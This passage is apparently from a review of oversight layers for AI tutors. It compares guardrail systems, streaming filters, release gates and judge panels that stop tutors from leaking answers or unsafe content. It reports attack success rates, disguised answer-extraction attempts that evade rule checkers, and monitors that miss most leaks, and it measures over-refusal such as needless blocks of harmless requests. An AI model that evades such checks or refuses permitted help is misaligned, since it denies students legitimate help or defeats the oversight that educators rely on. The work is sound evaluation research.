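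The table makes the progress look smoother than it was. After needless revisions had fallen to 0%, a later run produced another because the judge flagged a general fact about C++ as unsourced. The runs were so short that one reply could move a score by several points, and a single breach in 24 turns lowers compliance from 100% to 96%. Even if 24 independent turns all complied, the true breach rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

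Both simulated students had already mastered every topic, so that exams would not interrupt the conversations. Because high mastery lowers the ceiling, the runs mostly tested the tutor at its strictest and provide little evidence about how it treats beginners. Pisan plans a controlled study with real students, who will take a test without the tutor two weeks after the teaching.

### Three levels of risk

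Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026, *EGS*) built the Educational Guardrail System (EGS) for school-age users. It deals with unsuitable content but does not look for wrong arithmetic or hints that give too much away. It does most of its work before the tutor writes a draft.

It begins with a keyword filter. From about 20,000 candidates, the developers chose words that are much more common in unsafe messages than in safe ones, using the score

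S(w) = [(unsafe messages with w + 1) / (unsafe messages without w + 1)] ÷ [(safe messages with w + 1) / (safe messages without w + 1)]

A word found in 50 of 1,000 unsafe messages and 1 of 1,000 safe ones would score about 27. Experts cut the list to 350 terms that block a message outright. They had to review it because some high-scoring phrases also occur in ordinary schoolwork, as in "What is the difference between free speech and hate speech?"

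A classifier then gives each remaining sentence a probability of harm, and the highest one counts for the whole message:

- above 0.92, the system blocks the message;
- above 0.04 and up to 0.92, it adds guidance to the tutor's instructions;
- at 0.04 or below, the message goes straight to the tutor.

Fei and colleagues chose these thresholds by trying 100 values for each and keeping the pair with the best F1. The middle band is wide, since one sentence with a 5% score puts a message in it. A small language model sorts these messages into seven kinds of risk, such as bullying, mental illness or dangerous substances, with a general category for anything else. Each kind has its own prompt, which specifies what the tutor should refuse, which risks it should explain and what it should offer instead.

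How well EGS works therefore depends largely on whether this guidance suits students who meant no harm. In one example, a user asks for some urban horror stories. Without EGS, the model tells a few, while with EGS it warns that such stories can cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggests talking to a trusted adult if the user has been feeling low. Fei and colleagues present this as an improvement, but for a teenager who wanted a ghost story, it looks more like a false block.

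The last stage is an oversight layer in the strict sense. Another classifier checks the tutor's reply in consecutive windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If it flags any window, the system stops the reply.

Fei and colleagues compared EGS with two general-purpose safety filters. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Test set | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | EGS |
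|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.454 | 0.608 | 0.894 |
| XSTest | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.734 | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails | 0.647 | 0.876 | 0.887 |
| EduGuardBench (education) | 0.732 | 0.878 | 0.912 |
| Safe-Child-LLM (children) | 0.830 | 0.724 | 0.950 |
| The developers' own set (education) | 0.651 | 0.736 | 0.852 |

EGS scored highest on five of the seven sets. It had an advantage on the last one because the test questions came from the same process as its training data. Qwen3Guard did better on XSTest, which was designed to expose needless refusals. Fei and colleagues explain that EGS is deliberately stricter because some questions that are fine for adults need more care with children. That may be right, but an F1 score doesn't show whether a false block was deliberate or a mistake.

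Even with GPT-5.4, a strong model that newer ones have since overtaken, adding EGS raised F1 from 0.743 to 0.925 on EduGuardBench and from 0.917 to 0.962 on Safe-Child-LLM.

The evidence on the quality of refusals is harder to read. On harmful prompts from EduGuardBench, one model judge looked for replies that refuse, explain the risk and offer an alternative. Their share rose from 63% to 98% with EGS, and only 2% of replies did not refuse. A stricter judge found a clear refusal in just 64% of replies, up from 33%, and gave 36% the worst possible score. It used the formula

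risk score = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a clear refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s are marks from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific the reply is. A detailed harmful answer scores badly under this formula, but so might a detailed and harmless alternative that never actually says no. People would have to read those replies to find out which they were.

EGS also made the tutor more resistant to attack. Three automated attacks on the same model succeeded in 7%, 53% and 74% of cases without EGS, and in 0%, 4% and 6% with it. When the developers tested the stages separately, the guidance prompts contributed most to this resistance, and screening the student's message contributed most to detection on ToxicChat. Checking the tutor's reply also helped in both tests. The study did not involve any students.

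### What the learner has already read

Most chatbots stream their replies, showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest, so a student may already have read part of a reply by the time it is stopped. Fei and colleagues say their last check takes place before delivery, but they do not say whether each window stays hidden until the classifier has checked it.

A window of 512 tokens holds roughly 380 English words, which is longer than most hints. If the system hides each window until it has been checked, and the model writes 40 tokens a second, a student waits almost 13 seconds for the first word of a long explanation. If the system shows the text as the model writes it, the student can read an entire hint before the check begins.

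Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use the term "exposure window" for the time between when text is shown and when the filter judges it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) raises the same problem for private information. In 2023, Microsoft warned that its asynchronous filter, which runs while text is already appearing, could let some harmful passages through before it reacted, and offered the feature only to approved customers. Amazon's cloud service takes a safer approach by default, according to the AWS guide *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. It holds back one or more pieces of the reply until the filter has checked them, which adds some delay. Customers can choose an asynchronous mode instead.

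For a tutor, the size of the piece checked matters a great deal, because a platform cannot take back an answer once a student has read it. The earlier draft hint read, "Not quite. You need a common denominator. Change the fractions to 3/6 and 2/6, then add them to get 5/6." If the words appear as the model writes them, a search for 5/6 finds a match only at the end, when the student has seen the whole method. If the system checks the complete reply first, the student sees none of it. If it checks and releases one sentence at a time, the student sees the first two sentences, which make a reasonable hint, but not the third.

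*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works sentence by sentence. The generator writes into a hidden buffer. When a sentence is complete, the filter reads everything written so far while the generator writes the next one. The student sees each sentence only after it has passed the filter.

This adds little delay. An average reply in the test had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because writing the next piece took longer than checking the previous one.

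Across five general safety tests, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. With the buffer in place, a reader would have seen at most one sentence of each of these replies. The filter also interrupted 7.4% of safe replies, from about 4% to 15% depending on the test. Frequent checks give a reviewer more chances to be wrong. If a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sentences and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 15% of 16-sentence replies.

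Kavumba and colleagues trained a filter to predict, from only the beginning of a reply, how safe the rest is likely to be. For each beginning, they had four models write four continuations each, and the filter learned to estimate the average of a safety judge's scores for all 16. In tutoring, a similar filter might stop a hint at "Change the fractions to", because most continuations would supply 3/6 and 2/6. Nobody has tested this approach on answer leakage.

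Of 813 unsafe replies, the largest filter stopped 92.6% on time, meaning by the end of the sentence that human labelers marked as unsafe. It stopped 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. If each word appears as soon as it is generated, a reader could see most of the unsafe sentence even when the filter stops the reply on time.

Checking sentence by sentence will not catch faults in the reply as a whole, such as presenting too much material at once. There is little reason to stream short hints, since a model that writes 40 tokens a second finishes a two-sentence hint in about a second. Pisan's tutor streams ordinary prose but holds back each code block until it is complete, and on risky turns the judge reads the reply before the student does. A reply that gives the answer away in prose is not held back if the tutor has not classed the turn as risky.

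### Approving the activity in advance

Ul Haq's framework is for groups of students who develop ideas together in a shared digital workspace. Because this work has no answer key, the teacher decides beforehand which parts of it belong to the students.

For each activity, the teacher records the thinking students should do, the teaching purpose, the task with the group's work so far, and the product students must create themselves. Four rules use these entries to determine what the AI may try to achieve, when it may help, which part of the work it may discuss and what it must not do. For example, if a group is brainstorming ways to save energy at school, the AI may ask about the range of ideas on the board, but it may not add an idea, pick one out for attention or announce that the group has enough.

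The software stores the approved rules as a contract for that activity. When a group asks for help, the software screens the request for safety, checks that help is allowed at that point and loads the matching guidance. The generator then writes a draft and labels it with the permitted moves it uses, such as asking about the range of ideas.

A form check tests whether the declared move is on the list and the draft has the required structure. A separate language model then checks function: whether the draft carries out the declared move, and whether it supplies content that students should create, makes a decision for them, ends the activity too early, departs from the activity or uses unapproved material.

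The function check is meant to catch replies like the phone-app question, which might pass a check on form but still supply an idea. In one of Ul Haq's sample replies, the AI suggests that the brainstorming group hold a competition for the whole school and focus on that, so it gives the students an idea and also makes their decision for them. An acceptable reply begins, "What different kinds of possibilities have you listed?"

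If the judge is uncertain, the draft fails. The generator may get a limited number of retries, but it is told only the broad type of failure. Pisan's tutor gives more specific feedback by naming the broken rule at the start of the second attempt. If no draft passes, a group that asked for help gets an approved fallback or a referral to the teacher. If the group had not asked for help, the AI sends no message.

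A draft that passes still goes through a safety screen and a last check that it fits what the group is now doing. For example, a question about the third idea on the board is no use if the students have just deleted that idea.

The framework alerts the teacher when a student's words suggest that someone may be at risk. If the message comes from a known student, the student also privately receives a fixed acknowledgement. If the words appear in the shared workspace, the AI alerts the teacher without replying to the group or guessing who wrote them. These alerts concern what students write. The teacher approves the activity in advance and does not review each draft.

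This design is still a proposal. Ul Haq wrote the sample replies by hand, and the complete workflow has not yet been tested as a whole or tried in classrooms. Before any classroom use, independent raters would have to label test replies across the intended languages, age groups and activities, to show how often the judge passes bad replies and blocks good ones. The software would not run in a setting that had not been tested this way. This safeguard is sensible but could require a lot of labelling, since two languages, three age groups and six activities already make 36 combinations, even before separating help that students request from help that the AI offers. It is also unknown how much work the contracts would create for teachers.

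### What happens to a rejected draft

| Design | First response | If no acceptable draft results | What staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHelp | Keeps the better of two drafts; another model rewrites it if it contains a code block | No further step | Instructors can read students' requests and the replies |
| Pisan's data-structures tutor | Replaces forbidden code with a prepared line; after a "revise" verdict, the generator tries once more | Prepared message pointing to something useful | Logged verdicts and reasons; nightly audit of risky turns |
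| Educational Guardrail System | Stops the reply | No second attempt | No alert to staff |
| Co-creation framework (proposed) | Withholds the draft; may allow a limited retry | Approved fallback or referral to the teacher; silence if the AI was offering help unasked | Alerts about students at risk |

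## Experiments comparing raw and released output

To measure what an oversight layer changes, researchers can save a set of drafts, run the layer over them and compare each draft with the text a student would have seen. Because the drafts stay the same, any real difference comes from the layer. Kadir's August 2026 study, the fullest experiment of this kind on tutoring, found that checks can remove most of the answer leakage that automatic judges detect, but largely by replacing the tutor's replies with prepared text.

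### Five levels and a release rule

Before the generator writes a reply, the platform chooses one of the five levels of disclosure introduced earlier:

| Level | What the reply may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Ask for the student's next step, without giving numbers or a procedure |
| A1 | Point to a subgoal or a distinction, without the decisive calculation |
| A2 | State a concept, without applying it to the numbers in the problem |
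| A3 | Name a procedure and leave the student to carry it out |
| A4 | Give a worked answer, if there is authorisation for this problem |

Authorisation for A4 must come from an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. A student's claim to have permission is not enough.

A rule-based checker then compares the draft with the reference solution. It looks for the answer, numbers derived on the way to it, equations, decisive operations and signs of encoded text. In what Kadir calls high-assurance mode, a verifier language model also reads the conversation so far and the solution. The student sees the draft if the checker passes it and, in high-assurance mode, the verifier does too. Otherwise, the student sees the fallback for that level.

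The rule guarantees that every draft a student sees has passed the required checks, but those checks may miss a leak. Permission is easier to handle correctly. In 100 test cases, the system accepted all 60 legitimate requests, such as an authorised request for the answer, and rejected all 40 that relied on a student's own claim or on permission for a different problem. In 20 further cases where a worked answer was allowed, the generator gave it in only 14 and the fallback supplied it in the other six, so the layer gave students more help than the drafts did.

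### The same 599 drafts under different checks

For the main test, Gemini 3.5 wrote replies to 599 tutoring prompts, and Kadir kept those replies fixed while changing the checks. Three Gemini models judged the results without being shown which condition each text came from. A reply got a "majority flag" if at least two of them classified it as leaking. They also rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 2.

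| Text shown to the student | Drafts replaced | Majority flags | Flags from at least one judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 drafts, unchecked | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Rule checks with fallback | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.39 |
| Rule checks and verifier, with fallback | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Strict guard | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a tutor prompt, unchecked | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 |
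| Fixed A1 template | – | 0 | 54 | 1.37 |

The strict guard, tested as a separate condition, removed every majority flag, lowering the rate by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 35). It also replaced 97% of the drafts and reduced helpfulness by 0.62 on a scale one point wide. The ordinary rule checks replaced slightly fewer drafts and reduced helpfulness slightly less.

### Where the reduction came from

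Kadir tested the parts of the layer one at a time. When the checker recorded its verdicts but let every draft through, the results were the same as with no checks. Switching on the fallback reduced the majority flags from 181 to 11.

Most of that drop comes from the number of drafts replaced rather than the checker's judgment. If the system had chosen 503 drafts at random and replaced them with texts that never drew a majority flag, about 29 of the 181 flagged drafts would have remained (181 × 96/599), a reduction of about 152 flags. The checker removed 170, so it did choose better than chance.

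The same figures give a minimum for false blocks. The panel of judges did not find a leak by majority vote in 418 of the raw drafts. Even if the 503 replaced drafts included every draft the panel flagged, the layer must also have replaced at least 322 of these 418 (77%). Some of the 322 may have been leaks that the panel missed. But if a reviewer rejects most of the drafts that the judges consider sound, the system is hardly using the generator.

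The fixed template gave every student an A1 reply from prepared wording, with no draft from a language model. Its replies drew no majority flags and far fewer single-judge flags than those in any guarded condition, and they scored about the same for helpfulness as the guarded tutor's. The similar helpfulness scores are less surprising given that the guarded tutor showed prepared text about five times in six.

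Kadir also trained a program to choose the level for each student, using 942,816 logged events from an online mathematics platform. With the same prepared wording, its choices drew 232 flags from at least one judge, compared with 54 when A1 was always used, and were less helpful. The logs were poor training data because entries for hint requests almost never recorded whether the student was right. The program also chose only A0 and A1 in this test, so the result is little evidence of whether adapting among all five levels would help.

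Adding the verifier brought no clear gain. It received only the 96 drafts that had passed the checker and blocked two of them, but majority flags rose from 11 to 14. If only two texts changed between the conditions, at least one of the extra flags must have come from the panel judging the same text differently. A difference of three flags is therefore within measurement noise.

The comparison with the older Gemini 2.5 model gives the least support for a separate layer. With a tutor prompt and no guard, that model had 19 majority flags, about a tenth as many as the unchecked Gemini 3.5 drafts, and was almost as helpful. Google had included its LearnLM work in Gemini from the 2.5 series onwards. But Kadir changed the model and the prompt together, and the older model did not have the reference solution, so the test cannot show which difference mattered. It does show that the benefit of a release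 layer depends on the tutor it checks, because the Gemini 3.5 drafts were unusually leaky and left plenty for the layer to remove.

### Tests with students trying to get the answer

The verifier had little to do on the ordinary prompts. Kadir added it because the checker was unreliable against deliberate attempts to extract answers. On a first set of 200 cases written to test such attempts, the checker caught 40% of leaks and passed only 20% of the safe replies. Kadir rewrote the checker's rules until it got every case right, but it then caught none of the leaks in a new set of 200 cases that disguised the answer in other ways.

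The perfect score had measured how well the rules fitted cases Kadir had already seen, and Pisan's final scores had the same weakness. The verifier did much better on the new cases, catching 83 leaks out of 100 and passing 96% of the safe replies.

Kadir then repeated the test of the full system on 40 new problems, with 480 attempts to extract an answer. An outside service timestamped the protocol, including the analysis code, before the generator wrote any of the replies. An earlier run had failed because every call to the verifier returned an error. Kadir disclosed that run and excluded its problems from the new one.

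| | Raw | Released |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts with a majority flag | 42 of 480 | 8 of 480 |
| Attempts made in one message | 22 of 320 | 2 of 320 |
| Attempts made over several messages | 20 of 160 | 6 of 160 |

The overall drop was 7.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 13.1. The layer removed 35 of the 42 leaks but introduced one, in a sequence that had no majority flag until a fallback replaced part of it. Six of the eight remaining failures involved the same problem, so the rate could easily be better or worse on a platform with a different set of problems.

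The system used a fallback in 336 of the 800 turns, 117 times because of the checker and 219 because of the verifier. Helpfulness fell by 0.19, less than in the main test. The replication had no condition without the verifier, so it supports the layer as a whole but leaves the verifier's own contribution unclear.

### What the human raters found

The three judge models gave very different counts. In the raw replies of the replication, one flagged leaks in 275 of the 480 sequences, another in 41 and the third in 16. The majority vote flagged 42, close to the middle judge's count, because the majority mostly matches the middle judge when one judge flags more than half the material and another flags hardly any.

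Kadir also asked three people to rate unlabelled raw and released versions of 120 sequences. A majority of raters saw a leak in 32 of the 117 raw sequences with a clear verdict (27%) and 16 of the 119 such released ones (13%). The layer therefore halved the leakage they could see, whereas the panel's count in the replication had fallen by four-fifths. All three raters found the released versions less helpful, by 0.53 to 0.75 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

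These ratings have weaknesses of their own. Kadir chose the raters and added this analysis after the planned one. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from a kappa of 0.24, which is poor, to 0.63. Even so, they are the best available check on the panel, and the panel does badly against them. Its sensitivity was 0.104 and its specificity 0.989, which correspond to these counts:

| | Panel flagged a leak | Panel saw no leak | Total |
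|---|---|---|---|
| Raters saw a leak | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Raters saw no leak | 2 | 186 | 188 |

This panel's flags are usually correct, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that there is no leak. This weakens the main results, which rely largely on the absence of flags. The fall from 42 to 8 could reflect fewer blatant leaks, with subtler ones about as common as before.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct such a count when the judge's error rates are known:

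true share of leaks = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kadir's figures imply that the panel undercounts leaks whenever more than about 1.2% of replies contain one. In the replication, 8.8% of raw sequences and 1.7% of released sequences were flagged, which the formula converts to estimates of 82% and 6%. Neither estimate is believable given the raters' figures of 27% for raw sequences and 13% for released ones.

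The corrected estimate is unreliable because its denominator is only 0.093, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. The sensitivity was estimated from only 48 leaks, of which the panel caught five, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The corrected share of raw leaks would be 36% if the catch rate were 22%, but at 5% it would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

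Comparisons between two conditions are even more fragile, because using one pair of error rates for the two assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption on biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction's denominator was 0.094 for one judge's verdicts on one model and 0.382 for the same judge's verdicts on another, and a corrected comparison gave the wrong direction with high confidence.

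Raw tutor drafts and prepared fallbacks also differ considerably in style, so there is no reason to expect a judge to assess both equally accurately. The direction of Kadir's result is probably correct, because the human raters also found fewer leaks in the released output, but the size of the difference is much less certain. Given these figures, Kadir was right not to use the human ratings to adjust the panel's counts.

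A panel can also report zero leaks when some exist. If it catches about 10% of leaks, it would miss all of 27 leaks about one time in twenty. The strict guard's count of zero is more credible than this suggests, because only 18 of its 599 replies contained a model's draft. Few replies could therefore have leaked anything, unless the fallbacks themselves revealed something.

Outside education, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes food orders. Its automatic gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The system's model judge had often detected that something was wrong, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. No correction formula can recover the true rate from a gate like this, so people have to read some of the conversations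 it passed.

### How much help survives the checks

Helpfulness scores from a panel of models are a rough measure of what students lose. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) used a more concrete measure, the number of problems an honest student could still finish. They compared four release policies on the same tutor replies: no gate, a check for the final answer in each reply, a limit on disclosure within one session, and a "ledger" that records what each student has learned from the tutor across sessions.

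The ledger treats a solution as a set of linked steps. Before release, the software works out which steps the student could now complete from everything the tutor has disclosed. It withholds the reply if these include the final answer, or if

(steps the student could now derive but has not shown) / (all steps the student has not shown) > budget

For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 has four steps: the common denominator 6, the conversions to 3/6 and 2/6, and the answer 5/6. With a budget of 0.5, the tutor may give two of these steps, the denominator and one conversion, to a student who has done none of the work. Giving the other conversion too would exceed the budget, so the system would withhold it and ask a guiding question about that step. Steps the student has worked out alone do not count against the budget.

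Muttineni and colleagues tested the policies on two small open models acting as tutors, with 60 arithmetic problems each. Without a gate, directly pressing for the answer worked in 67% of attempts with one tutor and 75% with the other. All three gates reduced this to zero. Scripted honest students still finished 98% of the problems, compared with 99% and 100% without a gate.

The gates that considered only the current reply or session made no difference to leakage on the kind of attempt that was hardest to detect. The ledger cut leakage from 58% to 8% for one tutor and from 100% to 18% for the other, but it did no better than the within-session limit against attempts to collect the solution one step at a time.

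These gates reduce help much less than Kadir's do. One likely reason is that a budget of 0.5 lets the tutor disclose up to half the solution, whereas levels A0 and A1 forbid any decisive calculation. The problems were also easy to check, because every step had a definite number and software could recognise the pattern of operations. An essay or a proof would be much harder to divide into steps like this. Even on these problems, the ledger let through 20% and 43% of the hardest attempts when a weaker program analysed the problems, more than twice as many as with the better program.

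In a simulation with longer problems, Muttineni and colleagues varied the budget and recorded how weaker students fared:

| Budget | Step-by-step attempts that obtained the answer | Problems finished by weaker honest students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.6% | 85.9% |
| 0.40 | 19.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 24.6% | 94.0% |
| 0.60 | 27.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 33.0% | 95.2% |

Lowering the budget from 0.75 to 0.50 prevents 8.4 more leaks per 100 attempts, but honest students lose 1.2 problems per 100. Lowering it again to 0.25 prevents another 11.0 leaks, but honest students lose a further 8.1 problems. Somewhere between 0.50 and 0.25, the limit begins to affect mainly students who need the help. The losses could be larger in a classroom, because real students get frustrated and may give up sooner than scripted ones.

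*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 wrote hints and GPT-3.5, simulating a student, tested them before release. About 95% of the released hints were good, which matched human tutors, but the system offered a hint for only a little over 70% of requests. The models are obsolete, but reporting both numbers is still good practice, because a system could reach a high rate of good hints by withholding them whenever a question is difficult.

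Reporting both leaks and lost help still depends on someone knowing when a tutor should withhold help. In a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, several teachers judge whether particular moments in recorded tutoring sessions called for support or for more challenge, and a model then classifies what the AI tutor did. A tutor that always withholds help would fail whenever the teachers wanted support. Kadir's leakage flags don't penalize withholding too much, so helpfulness needs a separate score.

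### Comparisons between whole systems

Many studies compare a finished tutor with a simpler one. Such a comparison can show that one tutor is better, but usually not which part made it better. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) reports a clear example from March 2026, five months before the release-control study.

This "ensemble" tutor separates the choice of a teaching move from its wording. Fixed rules determine whether the student gets feedback, a hint, encouragement or the next problem, based on the student's attempts and estimated mastery. The rules allow a hint only after the student has tried the problem, and they limit the number of hints. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then words the chosen move. The comparison tutor used the same model for both steps, with a single prompt.

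Six experts compared 24 pairs of tutoring dialogues without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred the ensemble in 132 of 144 comparisons (91.7%) and the single-prompt tutor in 10, with two ties. The largest gap was in scaffolding (support that helps students take the next step themselves), where the ensemble scored 4.67 out of 5 and the single-prompt tutor scored 2.68. The experts preferred the single-prompt tutor on some trivial sums, such as 3 + 0, where the ensemble's extra support got in the way.

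The preference is strong, but the 144 comparisons cover only 24 pairs, so they are not independent tests. More importantly, the ensemble's rules act before the model writes, so it is not an oversight layer as defined here. Kadir describes no check on the finished wording, so a model told to encourage the student could still give a hint. The experts' preference supports planning the help in advance, but it is not evidence for or against reviewing drafts.

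The study also ran 2,400 simulations. The ensemble always followed the rule against hints before an attempt, as one would expect when ordinary code makes the decision, while the single-prompt tutor followed it 62% of the time. The single-prompt tutor gave 6.8 hints per dialogue, compared with the ensemble's 0.44, and its simulated students gained more mastery, 0.70 compared with 0.40. Kadir interprets the larger gain as inflated by too much help. That fits the Turkish trial, where students did better in practice than in the exam, but the simulations had no later test without the tutor to confirm it.

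*EduGuard*, published in July 2026, describes a tutor that reviews its drafts. The tutor searches approved course material, chooses a type of help, writes a reply with a small open model, and splits the reply into separate claims. Another model checks whether the course material supports each claim. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, or the reply gives away too much, the tutor tries again.

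A percentage cutoff treats long and short replies differently. A hint with two claims fails if one is unsupported, while an explanation with ten claims can pass with two unsupported. For a beginner, two false statements in a long explanation may do more harm than one in a short hint.

On 600 programming questions written by instructors and teaching assistants, *EduGuard* leaked answers in 9.8% of the cases where the rules restricted help. A tutor based on GPT-4o-mini, with a strong prompt against giving solutions, leaked answers in 22.7%. The two systems also differ in their language model, access to course material and rules for choosing help, so the gap cannot be attributed to the checks alone. *EduGuard* also received each assignment's policy, and the leakage score depended partly on the same instructors' labels.

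Removing one part at a time gives better evidence about what each contributes:

| Version of the tutor | Unsupported claims | Answer leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Without the separate verifier | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| Generator's own model as verifier | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Without the rules in the assignment policy | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Without the step that chooses the type of help | 7.5% | 27.0% |

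The verifier was built to reduce unsupported claims, and it roughly halved them. Its effect on leakage was smaller, and the confidence intervals with and without it overlap. Choosing the type of help before writing had a much larger effect on leakage. This result is consistent with the experts' preference for the ensemble tutor and suggests that developers should decide how much to disclose before they ask a reviewer to enforce that decision.

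*EduGuard* also reports what happened when its developers changed the limit on unsupported claims. The table shows three of the five limits they tried:

 

| Limit on unsupported claims in a reply | Unsupported claims overall | Safe replies needlessly refused or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% |
| 20% (the default) | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% |

Tightening the limit from 20% to 10%, the strictest setting, removed about one unsupported claim in every hundred but nearly doubled the number of unnecessary interventions. It also lowered correctness from 90.1% to 87.9%.

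Ten undergraduates then each solved one programming task with *EduGuard* and a matched task with the GPT-4o-mini tutor. Their average score rose from 68.4% before the session to 81.2% immediately after it with *EduGuard*, and from 67.9% to 74.2% with the other tutor. The fair comparison is between the final scores, which differ by seven points, but with ten students the confidence intervals overlap.

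Signs of overreliance, such as copying an answer unchanged, appeared at a rate of 17% with *EduGuard* and 38% with the other tutor. The researchers did not retest the students later. They also had no group that used *EduGuard* with its checks switched off, so they could not tell whether reviewing the drafts had helped the students.

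## Combining candidates, verdicts and feedback before release

Kadir's panel of three judges scored replies for an experiment, but an oversight layer can also combine several outputs before the student sees anything. For a hint on the sum 1/2 + 1/3, the system could generate five drafts and choose one, show a single draft to three reviewers and count their verdicts, or rewrite the draft to address the reviewers' comments. Developers call all of these "multi-agent" designs, but they have different weaknesses. Choosing among drafts can't produce a hint better than the best draft. Counting verdicts determines whether the hint is released but doesn't improve it. Rewriting can improve the hint, but it can also introduce a new fault.

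### Choosing among several drafts

If every draft ends in an answer that software can compare, the system can choose the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tried this on worked solutions that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote as hints for textbook problems. They generated ten solutions to each problem, and six undergraduates checked them, grouped those with the same final answer, and kept the answer from the largest group.

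| Subject | Single solutions that were wrong | Errors after a vote among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, but it does harm when the model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote among nine solutions is right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Repeated mistakes may explain why statistics improved less than algebra.

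The study is better known for its trial with 274 paid online participants, who took the same test before and after practice. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with hints by human tutors and 1.9 with no hints. The difference between the two kinds of hint was not statistically significant. The result is not evidence for voting, because the participants never saw hints chosen by vote. Bhandari had checked each hint by hand, which took about 38 seconds per hint, and dropped every problem whose hint was wrong.

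Even models newer than GPT-3.5 can agree on a wrong answer when the problems are hard. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tested a design that skips the checker whenever all the sampled solutions agree. On primary-school word problems, it skipped the check in 74.1% of cases. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the solutions agreed in only 10.1% of cases, and 46.2% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

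The same work calculated how strong a checker's evidence must be to overturn a vote among four solutions. If two solutions agree and the other two each give a different answer, the evidence must favour one of the minority answers by about 10 to 1. If three agree against one, the ratio must be 32 to 1. A model checking its own solutions never reached even the lower ratio, but an independent checker did.

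A vote on final answers is no help with most hints, since a good first hint has no final answer to compare. Here the system needs a judge to pick the best draft, as CodeHelp's program did when it kept the better of two replies. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, added an allowance for the fact that good teachers disagree about what to do next. A small tutoring model wrote 32 replies for each point in a mathematics dialogue. Another model estimated how likely a teacher would be to use each of several strategies there, and a judge scored every reply for its quality and its fit with each strategy. The system then released the reply with the highest expected score:

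expected score = sum, over all strategies, of (probability of the strategy × score of the reply under it)

They compared this with a cautious rule, which looks only at each reply's lowest score among the plausible strategies and picks the reply for which that score is highest. An invented example shows how the rules can differ:

| Reply | Score if a guiding question is best (70% likely) | Score if telling the answer is best (30% likely) | Expected score | Lowest score |
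|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are halves and thirds the same size?" | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| "Have another look at your working." | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |

Choosing by expected score selects the useful question, while the cautious rule selects the vague remark. The experiment showed a similar pattern. A separate scoring model rated the reply with the best expected score above a randomly drawn one in 54.3% of comparisons, but rated the cautious choice above a random one in only 39.3%. More than half the time, the strategies still rated as plausible included giving the solution and making a generic remark, so the cautious rule kept selecting replies that suited those. Even the better rule gained little, although it required writing and judging 32 drafts, and no students or teachers rated the results. Because models tend to rank their own writing higher, the judge should not be the model that wrote the drafts.

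### Counting verdicts

Suppose three reviewers check each draft for the same fault. Each reviewer catches 80% of faulty drafts and passes 95% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty.

| The system rejects a draft if | Faulty drafts caught | Sound drafts passed | Faulty drafts released | Sound drafts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
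| its only reviewer objects | 80.0% | 95.0% | 20 | 45 |
| any of three reviewers objects | 99.2% | 85.7% | 1 | 128 |
| at least two object | 89.6% | 99.3% | 10 | 7 |
| all three object | 51.2% | 99.99% | 49 | 0 |

Under the "any" rule, a faulty draft escapes only if all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. A sound draft gets through only if all three pass it, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%. Under the majority rule, the catch rate is the probability that all three object plus the probability that exactly two do, or 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

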